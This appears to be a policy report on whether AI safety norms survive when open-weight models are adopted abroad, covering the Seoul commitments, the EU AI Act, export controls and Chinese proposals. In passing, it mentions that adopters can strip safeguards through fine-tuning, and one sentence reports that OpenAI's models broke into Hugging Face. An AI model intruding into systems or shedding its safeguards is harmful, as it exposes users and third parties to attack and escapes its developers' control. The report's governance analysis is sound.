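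Some of the most striking answers have more than one possible explanation. Malaysia has its own one-China policy, so a Malaysian developer could have trained NurAI to reject Taiwanese independence regardless of its DeepSeek base. A stray apostrophe switched NurAI's answer from balanced to official, which suggests the Chinese base was responsible, but this is a single example. The Emirati model's evasions in Arabic could come from its developers, or from Qwen's training on questions about China carrying over to questions about another government. Asking the unmodified Qwen2.5 about the Yemeni prisons in Arabic would largely settle which.

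The health ministry would care more about refusals of dangerous requests, but knowing that Latam-GPT started from Llama, or Sunflower from Qwen, doesn't show how much of Meta's or Alibaba's safety training either one kept. SEA-LION is an unusually good test case because one developer adapted models from several suppliers to the same region. Researchers could give the same jailbreaks to the Gemma, Qwen and Apertus editions of version 4 and to their base models. If the editions still differed in the way their base models do, the suppliers' norms would have survived. If the editions had converged, the Singaporean training would be the better explanation. Nguyen and colleagues report about 500 billion tokens of regional training for the Gemma edition and 100 billion for the Qwen one, so the match is imperfect, but it is closer than any comparison between models from different countries.

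## Summit declarations and company commitments: what signing changed

Singapore signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024. Two years later, its national AI programme released a SEA-LION model whose card says it "has not been aligned for safety". The release did not breach the declaration, in which ten countries and the European Union affirm their dedication to cooperation and dialogue but do not undertake to test any particular model (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024).

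Companies have promised more than governments, so they provide most of the evidence on whether signing changes anything.

### What the signatories promised

All of these are voluntary commitments. (Military AI has separate declarations.)

| Instrument | Who agreed | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries | Cooperation on the risks of the most advanced models |
| G7 Hiroshima code, 2023, with company reports since 2025 | Companies that choose to report | Public answers on risk assessment, security, transparency and incidents |
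| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | A published safety framework, tests, and no release if the risk stays too high |
| Chinese AI safety commitments, 2024 | Companies including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai | Risk baselines, safety tests and assessment of misuse |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 64 signatories, without the US and UK | Support for open-source AI, with no common approach to advanced models |
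| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 88 countries and organisations | Wider access to AI and voluntary work on security |
| New Delhi company commitments, 2026 | Indian and foreign companies | Data on how people use AI, and tests in more languages |

The Seoul commitments are the most demanding. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) requires each company to publish a safety framework. The framework sets a limit above which the company would consider a model's risk intolerable, and explains how the company will measure the risk and keep it below the limit. The company chooses the limit, with advice from others such as its home government. It promises not to develop or deploy a model if it can't get the risk below the limit.

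The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks. MLex (2025) reported that days before the summit, two American companies, Nvidia and Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the original 16.

Later summits focused less on severe risks. Özcan and colleagues note that the Paris statement endorsed open-source AI for the public without distinguishing the most advanced models. The New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, recognises that security is important but mentions only "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in it.

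The change is clearest in the companies' commitments. In 2024 they promised to hold back a model that was too dangerous. According to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), in 2026 they promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan that delegates had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control more urgently than ever, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome".

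The New Delhi statement was weaker than the Paris one but attracted more support. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reports that the United States and Britain, which had not signed the Paris statement, both endorsed the New Delhi one, as did China. That may be partly because it required so little of them.

For the health ministry, the promise on languages could matter more than the one on severe risks, because guard models often perform worse in languages other than English. But the commitment is to strengthen testing, and it doesn't specify how many languages to test or what standard a model must meet.

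The New Delhi summit also gave advocates of AI exports a chance to promote American technology. Nolan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech there and urged countries to base their systems on American technology and build their own capabilities on top of it.

### From a signature to a model card

Suppose the ministry's supplier signed at Seoul. Its framework might bar the release of a model that could guide a biology graduate through making a dangerous virus. Before release, specialists try to get that guidance out of the model. If they succeed, the company has to add safeguards and test again, or withhold the model. The signatories also agreed to publicly report a model's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses. Companies usually do this in a model card, which the ministry can read.

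Meta followed nearly all of these steps in 2026 with Muse Spark, the model whose weights it withheld. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Meta judged that safeguards had reduced the model's chemical and biological risk from "high" to "moderate or lower". It then released the model as a service, along with a long safety report.

This case also shows why the process works less well for open-weight models. Some of the safeguards that brought Muse Spark below the limit presumably run on Meta's servers, and an adopter with the weights could leave them out or train them away. A model can therefore be cleared under a framework for hosted access but not for download. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a company should publish an advanced model's weights, so each signatory must decide for itself.

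The commitments cover only "frontier" models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a small model that fits on a clinic's laptop would probably fall outside them. Their security passages concern "unreleased" weights, and they don't specify what a company should do about weights that people have already downloaded.

One company's restraint also doesn't bind its competitors. In 2025 Anthropic judged that its model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept the weights private. Özcan and colleagues point out that by July an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, was scoring higher than Opus 4 on overall capability benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so R1 may have been less useful for making weapons, but DeepSeek published no tests that would show whether it was.

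An adopter that has signed nothing has no duties under the summit declarations or company commitments. When the ministry trains its copy on nurses' questions, it makes a new model that no company promised to test.

Even a signatory can pass on a model without adding safety tests. Nvidia signed the commitments and has published a framework, but its model card for Moonshot's Kimi K3 includes no safety results. The commitments refer to companies' own models, and Nvidia can fairly say that Kimi is not one of its own. G42, a signatory from the United Arab Emirates, helped release K2 Think, which its developers built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The commitments don't mention derivatives, and it is hard to tell whether K2 Think counts as G42's own frontier model.

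### How many companies complied

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists 12 of the 20 signatories in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as having published a framework for severe risks. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China, Mistral from France, the Technology Innovation Institute from the UAE, and Inflection from the United States. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices, but METR does not count either as such a framework.

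Publication rates differed widely by nationality. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework, compared with none of the three Chinese companies and three of the six signatories from other countries.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine of the twelve frameworks name capabilities that would trigger stronger protections, while those of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia do not. The Seoul text allows companies to define their limits in other ways, such as by estimated risk or by where people will use the model, so this isn't necessarily a breach. But a limit based on a named capability is easier for an outsider to check.

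The Future of Life Institute's index measures a wider range of conduct. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Seven independent experts gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute converted the letters into numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), averaged them within each area, and then averaged the six areas.

Anthropic came first with 2.66, about a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and the other five companies were all below 1. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul. The index's evidence on individual practices can be sorted by signature:

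| Practice | Seven signatories | Alibaba and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | 5 | 0 |
| Published tests of its main model for dangerous abilities | 5 | 0 |
| Described outside testing before release | 4 | 0 |
| Reported an independent review of its own safety tests | 0 | 0 |
| Reported under the G7 scheme | 3 | 0 |

At first sight, signing looks very effective. But all five signatories with a framework are American, and neither of the non-signatories is. Americans and Chinese companies differ in their laws, customers and investors as well as in what they signed. The G7 row is particularly unfair to the Chinese companies, since their country isn't in the G7. (Meta, xAI and Mistral are based in G7 countries and didn't report either.)

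The scores also have weaknesses. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, so a company with good but unpublished practices would score badly. Companies also get credit for signing and for answering the institute's own survey, so the index isn't a fully independent measure of what signing achieves.

Companies can weaken a safety framework after publishing it. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve" as long as they explain the changes publicly, so a company could loosen its limits considerably and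 still argue that it was keeping its commitments.

Other trackers found similar gaps between promises and practice. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on labelling AI-made content and worst on securing their model weights. It also describes an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that reported under the G7 scheme. Few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their safety controls matched real-world outcomes.

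### Z.ai and the exporters that did not sign

A better comparison would include only companies that publish weights. Z.ai signed at Seoul under its old name, Zhipu, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not among the 20 signatories. Mistral, which also publishes weights, is a useful addition because it signed but isn't Chinese.

| Company | Signed at Seoul | Signed the Chinese commitments | Published framework | Index score, 2026 |
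|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | No | 0.88 |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Yes | No | No | 0.33 |

The two signatories average 0.61 and the two non-signatories 0.67. Four companies are far too few for that gap to mean anything, but there is no sign of an advantage from signing. The two non-signatories, Alibaba and DeepSeek, differ from each other far more than Alibaba differs from Z.ai, which signed. All four companies received an F for risk assessment.

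Their documentation is also similar. Z.ai reported that the version of GLM-5 it released was the one it had evaluated for safety, but gave no details of the evaluation. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. At Seoul, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, had called it "imperative that we prioritize the development of robust safety measures" (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*). The index found no published tests for dangerous abilities in the flagship models of Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral.

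Moonshot is harder to assess because the index does not cover it. The outside audit of Kimi K3 describes the model's behaviour but can't show what Moonshot tested before release.

Z.ai looks more careful in a few respects. The index's reviewers considered it more transparent than the other Chinese companies, and it was the only one to answer the institute's survey. Its GLM-5.2 was the most cautious of the Chinese models in CAISI's biology test, and its two-week delay in publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the kind of step the Seoul commitments describe.

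The signature is a weak explanation for any of this. The delay came more than two years after Seoul and followed a jump in the model's hacking ability, which might have worried any company. Z.ai may also have signed because its managers already cared more about safety. Zhang personally endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which the Seoul commitments didn't require him to do. Mistral also signed, but in the tests by Cao and colleagues, its Ministral-8B complied with harmful requests far more often than the Qwen3 models from Alibaba, which hadn't signed.

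The comparison has a further problem, because Alibaba and DeepSeek also made commitments, though only in China. Like Z.ai, they signed those published by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. According to the index, signatories agree to define realistic "safety risk baselines", run regular security tests, and assess how people could abuse AI in frontier fields, which overlaps with the Seoul commitments. If both sets of commitments work equally well, Z.ai and Alibaba would look the same even though both had improved. But none of the three companies has published its own framework under either set, so it seems more likely that neither set did much to make them disclose how they manage severe risks.

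Chinese companies may see less point in voluntary frameworks. The index suggests that they look to regulators for instructions, and that recommended national standards often work as rules in practice. The reviewers credited China's regulatory environment, not company leadership, for most of the safety ratings that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek received. So an adopter of a Chinese model is more likely to inherit what Chinese law requires than what the model's maker signed abroad.

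### Did the commitments only record existing practice?

Critics who doubt that signing changed much can point to the Seoul text, in which companies promised to apply "current best practices". Some companies had begun publishing safety protocols in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). When OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs welcomed the commitments, she cited the framework her company had adopted the year before, and IBM responded by describing what it already did.

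The dates of the other frameworks suggest that the commitments had some effect. METR's first survey, in 2024, compared three frameworks. By March 2025 there were twelve, and Bengio and colleagues report that companies announced more than half of them in 2025. At least seven therefore came out in the first three months of that year, close to the deadline set at Seoul. So many companies are unlikely to have chosen the same few weeks independently.

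Of the possible causes, the Paris deadline fits the timing best, and METR's list contains no framework from a company that had not signed the commitments. But companies may also have been preparing for the EU's rules for general-purpose models, which were due to take effect that August, and some may have copied their competitors.

Progress stopped soon afterwards. Bengio and colleagues named the same twelve companies in November 2025, and in the summer of 2026 the index still listed no framework from Z.ai or Mistral. The deadline seems to have prompted companies that were willing to publish, but there was no penalty to make the others do so. American states have since passed laws that require such frameworks from large developers, so it will be harder to credit later improvements to the Seoul commitments.

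The frameworks' effect on how companies test and release models is less clear. The index's reviewers thought xAI's thresholds were "effectively non-binding", because nobody in particular had the authority to act on them. None of the nine companies reported a controlled trial of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm, although Anthropic had run such trials on the previous version. OpenAI tested its planned open-weight model against its own framework in 2025 and delayed the release for safety reasons. Özcan and colleagues think this may set a useful precedent. But OpenAI had that framework before Seoul, so it might have done the same without signing anything.

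### Safety institutes and shared tests

Defenders of the summits can argue that the summits' main achievement was to create institutions and a common language, which counting frameworks misses. In *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the law firm Freshfields values the new network of government safety institutes and the presence of American and Chinese companies on one list. Terms such as "threshold" and "severe risk" now have similar meanings in documents from several countries, which allows METR to compare the frameworks element by element.

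The summits also gave governments a shared source of evidence. At Seoul, states resolved to support further editions of an international scientific report on AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The report's advisory panel includes representatives of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. A ministry with no AI specialists can read the report's summary of how easily adopters lose or remove a model's safeguards.

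Joint testing has gone furthest. At the time of the Bletchley summit, eight companies agreed to "deepen" access to their future models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. The index reports that by 2026 the British institute had tested Anthropic's Opus 4.7 before its release, and the British and American institutes had both tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI also showed the British testers prototype safeguards and other unpublished information.

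These tests depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI decides what its reports include about the results, and some government findings stay private. External tests of GPT-5.5 finished only after OpenAI's staff had been using the model widely. The companies that grant such access mostly don't publish the weights of their best models, so the tests do little for adopters who need to download a model.

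The institutes can test an open-weight model without the developer's invitation. Moonshot signed nothing at Seoul, but the British and American institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3 and published their findings on its hacking ability. Any government, signatory or not, can read that evaluation before building on the model. The evaluation doesn't include a refusal rate, though, so the ministry would still have to measure which requests its nurses' assistant refuses.

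## Treaties and binding law: what reaches a model after release

No treaty in force regulates the release or adoption of AI models. General treaties on human rights or biological weapons bind governments that use AI, but they have no rules about publishing a model's weights or changing a model after download. Nobody can yet compare countries that joined a treaty on AI models with countries that didn't, so the view that only treaties can spread safety norms remains untested.

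Some binding law reaches across borders without a treaty. The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers whose models are available in Europe, and an exporting country's government can restrict a model before its developer releases it.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention requires each government that joins to have measures to identify, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These must include monitoring, written records of the risks and, "where appropriate", tests of a system before its first use and after any significant modification.

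This would work fairly well for the nurses' assistant, because the convention applies directly to public authorities. The health ministry's government would have to consider testing the foreign model when it arrived and again after the ministry retrained it. No developer's voluntary commitment covers the second test. But the phrase "where appropriate" gives the government a lot of discretion, and the convention doesn't specify what a model should refuse.

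The Council of Europe's convention contains much less on the release of models. Research and development mostly falls outside it until a system is available for use. The Council of Europe explains in a brochure that the convention "does not regulate technology", and its *Explanatory Report* (2024) adds that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway chose the first option and Ukraine the second, while the EU declared that it would apply the principles through its existing AI Act. The convention therefore adds little to the law that companies selling AI in the EU already face.

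Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effect. "Exemption" slightly overstates it, because every party must still address the risks that companies create, but a government that did very little could claim to have complied. The gap is clearer in security, because governments need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law, and the convention does not cover national defence. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who doubts that anyone can effectively enforce principles so broad and so full of caveats. Parties report on what they have done and settle disputes by negotiation, and the convention provides for no fines.

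By October 23, 2026, the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Canada and the EU, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member countries, and the EU doesn't count towards those three. Even if the fifth ratification came in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. American ratification looks unlikely because the current administration has rejected centralised oversight of AI.

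Many adopters can't join the convention yet. Only Council of Europe members, the EU and the countries that took part in the negotiations may sign. That leaves out Singapore, Malaysia, South Korea and Uganda, where developers are building on foreign models. These countries must wait until the convention is in force and its parties unanimously agree to invite them.

### How European law reaches a foreign developer

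The AI Act applies to foreign companies that supply the European market, whether or not their governments consent. A company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU as part of its business counts as the model's provider, wherever it is based. Uploading the weights to a public download site is enough, so a Chinese company can take on European duties without opening an office in Europe.

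The duties depend on the licence and on how much computing went into training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). The European Commission's *General FAQ* says a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", though its provider can argue otherwise.

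| Duty | Most models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk, open or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety tests, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

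The documentation for companies that build on a model could carry a releaser's norms to adopters. It must cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy and technical details, along with integration instructions and information about its training data. The provider of a closed model therefore has to tell adopters which uses it forbids. The Commission's list of required contents doesn't mention refusal rates, so an adopter that wanted them might still have to run its own tests.

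The exemption removes this duty for most of the models that adopters download. The Act's reasoning is that publishing the weights, the architecture and information on usage already makes a developer transparent. But an ordinary adopter can't learn from the weights what the developer tested, and the cards of popular open models often leave that out too. To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let people use, change and share the model "without monetisation". Moonshot might not qualify for Kimi K3, because the model's licence requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

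The systemic-risk duties are the closest thing in force to a binding safety norm for exported models, and they apply even to models released under a free licence. They require the provider, among other things, to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. A model card without safety results doesn't prove a breach, because the results may be in a file that only the authorities can see.

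A ministry outside Europe has no rights under the Act but may still benefit from it, because a developer that has tested and documented a model for Europe may find it cheaper to release the same version everywhere. Legal scholars call this the Brussels effect. A developer can also keep a model out of Europe, as Meta did with the Llama models that handle images. If the developer clearly rules out any use in the EU, the duties pass to whoever builds the model into a product and sells it there.

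### When an adopter becomes a provider

An adopter who changes a model enough becomes the provider of the new version. The Commission usually considers the change large enough if the further training uses more than a third as much computation as the original training did.

Suppose a contractor wants to sell the nurses' assistant to clinics in an EU country. The parent has 8 billion parameters (individual weights), and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb gives the computing used:

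training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

A third of that is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Three projects of different sizes would come out as follows:

| Further training | Tokens | Compute | Share of the original | Provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 nurses' answers of 500 tokens, used three times | 15 million | 7.2 × 10¹⁷ | One millionth | No |
| A regional programme like SEA-LION's on Gemma | 500 billion | 2.4 × 10²² | 3% | No |
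| A near-complete national retraining | 6 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 40% | Yes |

In the first two cases the contractor has no duties for the model itself, though it may have some for the finished product. In the third it must appoint an EU representative and document its changes, including the new training data, but it need not document the whole model. If the parent model posed a systemic risk, the law would presume that the new version does too, and the contractor would also have to run the safety tests.

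All this applies only because the contractor is selling in Europe. If the assistant stayed in the ministry's country, the contractor could retrain it to any extent without having any obligations under the Act.

Some developers don't disclose how much computing they used. If the contractor can't estimate the figure, the threshold for an ordinary model falls to a third of 10²³ FLOP, or 3.3 × 10²². That is about a seventh of the threshold in the example, so a developer that withholds the figure can create extra duties for those who adopt its model.

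The main problem for safety norms is that the amount of computing used is a poor measure of what an adopter has changed. Cao and colleagues badly weakened a model's refusals with 1,600 harmless examples, even fewer than the nurses' answers in the table. Under a law based only on computing, the result would count as essentially the same model. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, however, and the one-third figure is only an indication that a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. The Commission could therefore argue that stripping the refusals from a very powerful model changes the risk, however little computing that took.

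The high threshold also weakens Colville and colleagues' point that European law discourages companies from retraining a model to remove Chinese political content. Perplexity's retraining of R1, for instance, almost certainly used far less than a third of the compute used for the original training. Cost and lack of interest probably discourage such retraining more than the AI Act does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

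The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't punish anyone for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections, impose fines and have a model withdrawn from the market, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report from the Chinese business news site Yicai. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million.

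Companies that build on somebody else's model also have their own channel for complaints about a provider's failures on documentation, copyright and cybersecurity. An ordinary model licence gives adopters no such channel. If a hospital in Lyon received no usable documentation for a closed model, its software supplier could complain to the AI Office, whereas a hospital in Nairobi could only ask the developer for it.

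The Act's 2026 amendment did not delay these powers, but it postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that other EU laws already regulate. Some medical systems fall into these groups, so the rules closest to a clinic's daily work may be the last to apply. The amendment also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, starting on December 2, 2026. This ban applies in Europe whichever country the underlying model came from.

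How well the AI Office will use its powers is uncertain. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers began. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. National regulators are behind too. By March 2026, only eight member countries had told the Commission which office would be their point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. Models that were on the market before August 2025, including many of the older Llama and Qwen versions that adopters have built on, have until August 2027 to comply.

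Even a well-staffed office could do little about copies outside Europe. If the Commission made a developer withdraw an open-weight model from the EU market, a ministry in Asia or Africa could keep using the copy it had already downloaded. The Act has its best chance of affecting that ministry before release, when the developer is deciding what to test.

### What American export controls can reach

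The countries where developers train the leading models could intervene at that earlier point without a treaty. The American government has tried, but has so far had little success with model weights.

The Biden administration's chip rule of January 2025 would also have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, but it did not cover weights that a developer had already published. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that the Trump administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect and did not replace it. They conclude that Washington has no legal tool for controlling weights.

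They also describe how, by July 2026, the American debate had shifted towards banning open-weight models from particular countries and requiring labels that show a model's origin. Such measures would control adoption in the United States rather than exports from it. A label could help an American hospital find out whose political rules and refusals might come with a model. A ban based on origin, like the one in the American export program, would apply regardless of how a model behaves.

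Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls on open-weight models work only at the right chokepoints. His opening example is an order that required an export licence for foreign users and led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Officials had to treat use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, and Khawam asks whether the law allows that.

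The order stopped access because no customer had a copy. Customers also have no copy of an open-weight model before its release, so a government with the necessary legal power could require tests then and refuse permission to publish if the results were bad. If it approved a dangerous model by mistake, it could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

Chips are another possible chokepoint, but mostly for large models. A government that couldn't buy or rent advanced chips would struggle to run a model as large as Kimi K3 for a whole health service, but a clinic could run a compressed model on a laptop without any controlled chips. Even where chip controls limit who can run a model, they don't affect what it refuses.

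Export controls could carry norms about a model's behaviour if a licence required the developer to test the model's refusals or the customer to install a guard model, but the June order only denied foreigners access.

### Signs of tiered rules in China

Chinese controls would affect more adopters, since most new derivatives start from Chinese models. Cheung and Wang report that Beijing is converging on a "tiered" approach to open weights. Chen Bing of Nankai University put forward the most detailed version in May 2026, at a meeting convened by a court within China's Supreme People's Court:

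- Developers of basic, general-purpose open-source technology would only have to file it with a regulator.
- The most advanced technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
- Technology central to national security would in principle stay closed, or open only to a limited extent.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find weaknesses in computer systems. The list would put the state in charge of the sort of safety norm that the Seoul commitments left to each company. Applied strictly, it might have kept GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from the public, because government testers found that both models would help develop exploits.

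None of this is law. Cheung and Wang describe it as a discussion among legal scholars and in Party media that is gaining support. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the idea to the general public. The Ministry of Commerce has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials there suggested treating the leak or theft of AI technology as a national security offence, which seems meant more to protect trade secrets than foreign users.

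China also has strong reasons to keep publishing its models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the country has only 5% of America's computing power. Open release lets developers elsewhere improve Chinese models and lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to them. It also allows Chinese ministries, banks and the military to run models on their own machines without depending on a supplier who could cut them off. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use them in a way that would threaten China. That argument considers only China's security, and a smaller country with weaker computer defences might see the risk differently.

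If Beijing adopted tiers, the health ministry would probably still get its model, because a small general-purpose model would fall in the lowest tier, where the proposal would require only a filing. But a few very capable models in the top tier would arrive later, in weakened form or not at all. Adopters abroad would then be following, without any say in it, a Chinese judgement about what is too dangerous to share, as they already do with some political content.

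### Talks between states

Governments have also created new forums for discussion. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated aim is to close the "intelligence gap" for developing countries. Cheung and Wang compare it with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a decade earlier. The new organisation's main resource is access to models rather than money.

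In a June 2026 article with Xu Lei, the Chinese law professor Zhang Huibin argues that China might gain from this because countries that receive good open models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". He calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own. The American AI Exports Program is based on nearly the same theory.

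The evidence supports only part of his theory. Adopters often keep a model's refusals and slants, but keeping them without noticing isn't the same as accepting the maker's standards. Singapore's developers, for example, used Qwen's weights but turned down Alibaba's guard model. Cheung and Wang also point out that Chinese developers have already handed over the benefits of their models, whereas a bank can pay out a loan in stages. A country can have the model without joining the organisation or following any of its future rules.

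The United States and China have also agreed to talk. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel could help each government learn what had happened if something like the attack on Hugging Face occurred across a border. It doesn't require developers in either country to test anything.

The United Nations has the widest membership and the weakest powers. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance, neither of which can make rules. (Talks on autonomous weapons are separate.)

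Few of these measures are binding, and the binding ones have little hold on a model that an adopter has already downloaded.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on a copy already in an adopter's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories, one ratification, not in force | None yet |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding, with fines since August 2026 | Can keep the model off the European market |
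| US export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding for 18 days, then lifted | None, because nobody had copies |
| US licence rule for closed weights | Rescinded before it took effect | None |
| Chinese tiers for open weights | Under discussion | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founded in July 2026 | None known |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Announced | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Created in 2025, advisory | None |

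### Supply with conditions attached

Exports and agreements can work together, because a supplier can refuse to sell until the buyer's government signs an agreement. Nuclear trade works this way. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect their nuclear material, and suppliers may sell them reactors and fuel only under those inspections. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like that agency.

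Suppose an exporting country offered the ministry a model on the condition that its government sign an agreement to test every derivative. The government signs, and the ministry downloads the weights but never runs a test. A nuclear supplier could respond to a breach like this by withholding fuel until the reactor eventually shut down, but the ministry's model would keep working indefinitely. Inspectors can also measure uranium and notice when some is missing, whereas the ministry could give a neighbouring country a copy of the weights and nothing would be missing. A supplier of weights can therefore attach conditions to the first delivery but has very little power to enforce them afterwards.

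Some parts of the AI trade are closer to nuclear fuel. A supplier can end hosted access at any time. Chips are physical, so inspectors can count them, though smugglers can move them. A supplier can also withhold its next model, but a ministry that only needs answers about wound care may be content with the old one for years.

The American agreement to supply chips to Qatar already follows this pattern. A supplier could in principle add a condition about model behaviour, such as safety tests on any model that the data centre offers to the public. Such an agreement would cover derivatives as well as original models, whichever country the weights came from, but not models running on ordinary computers elsewhere.

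Competition also makes conditional supply difficult. The main nuclear exporters coordinate their conditions through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so a buyer who rejects one supplier's terms can't easily go to another. In AI, a ministry that found American conditions too demanding could download a Chinese model the same day. The United States and China would therefore need to reach an agreement before either could ask much of anyone else.

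## Military use: one restriction tried by licence, contract and declaration

Licences, contracts, declarations and treaties usually contain different norms, so they can rarely be compared fairly. Limits on military AI are an exception. Since 2023, companies and governments have used licences, contracts and declarations to try to restrict what armed forces do with AI, and have argued about a treaty. The limits differ in breadth, since a ban on all military use covers far more than a rule that a person must approve an attack. But they all apply to states with their own engineers and lawyers and strong reasons to resist, so military use is a harder test than the case of the health ministry and its nurses.

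### Llama's ban and ChatBIT

Meta's acceptable use policy for Llama prohibited "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage, according to GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers*. That wording made no exception for friendly armies or harmless tasks. If the army in the health ministry's country had wanted a Llama-based assistant for nurses in its field hospitals, it would probably have needed Meta's permission.

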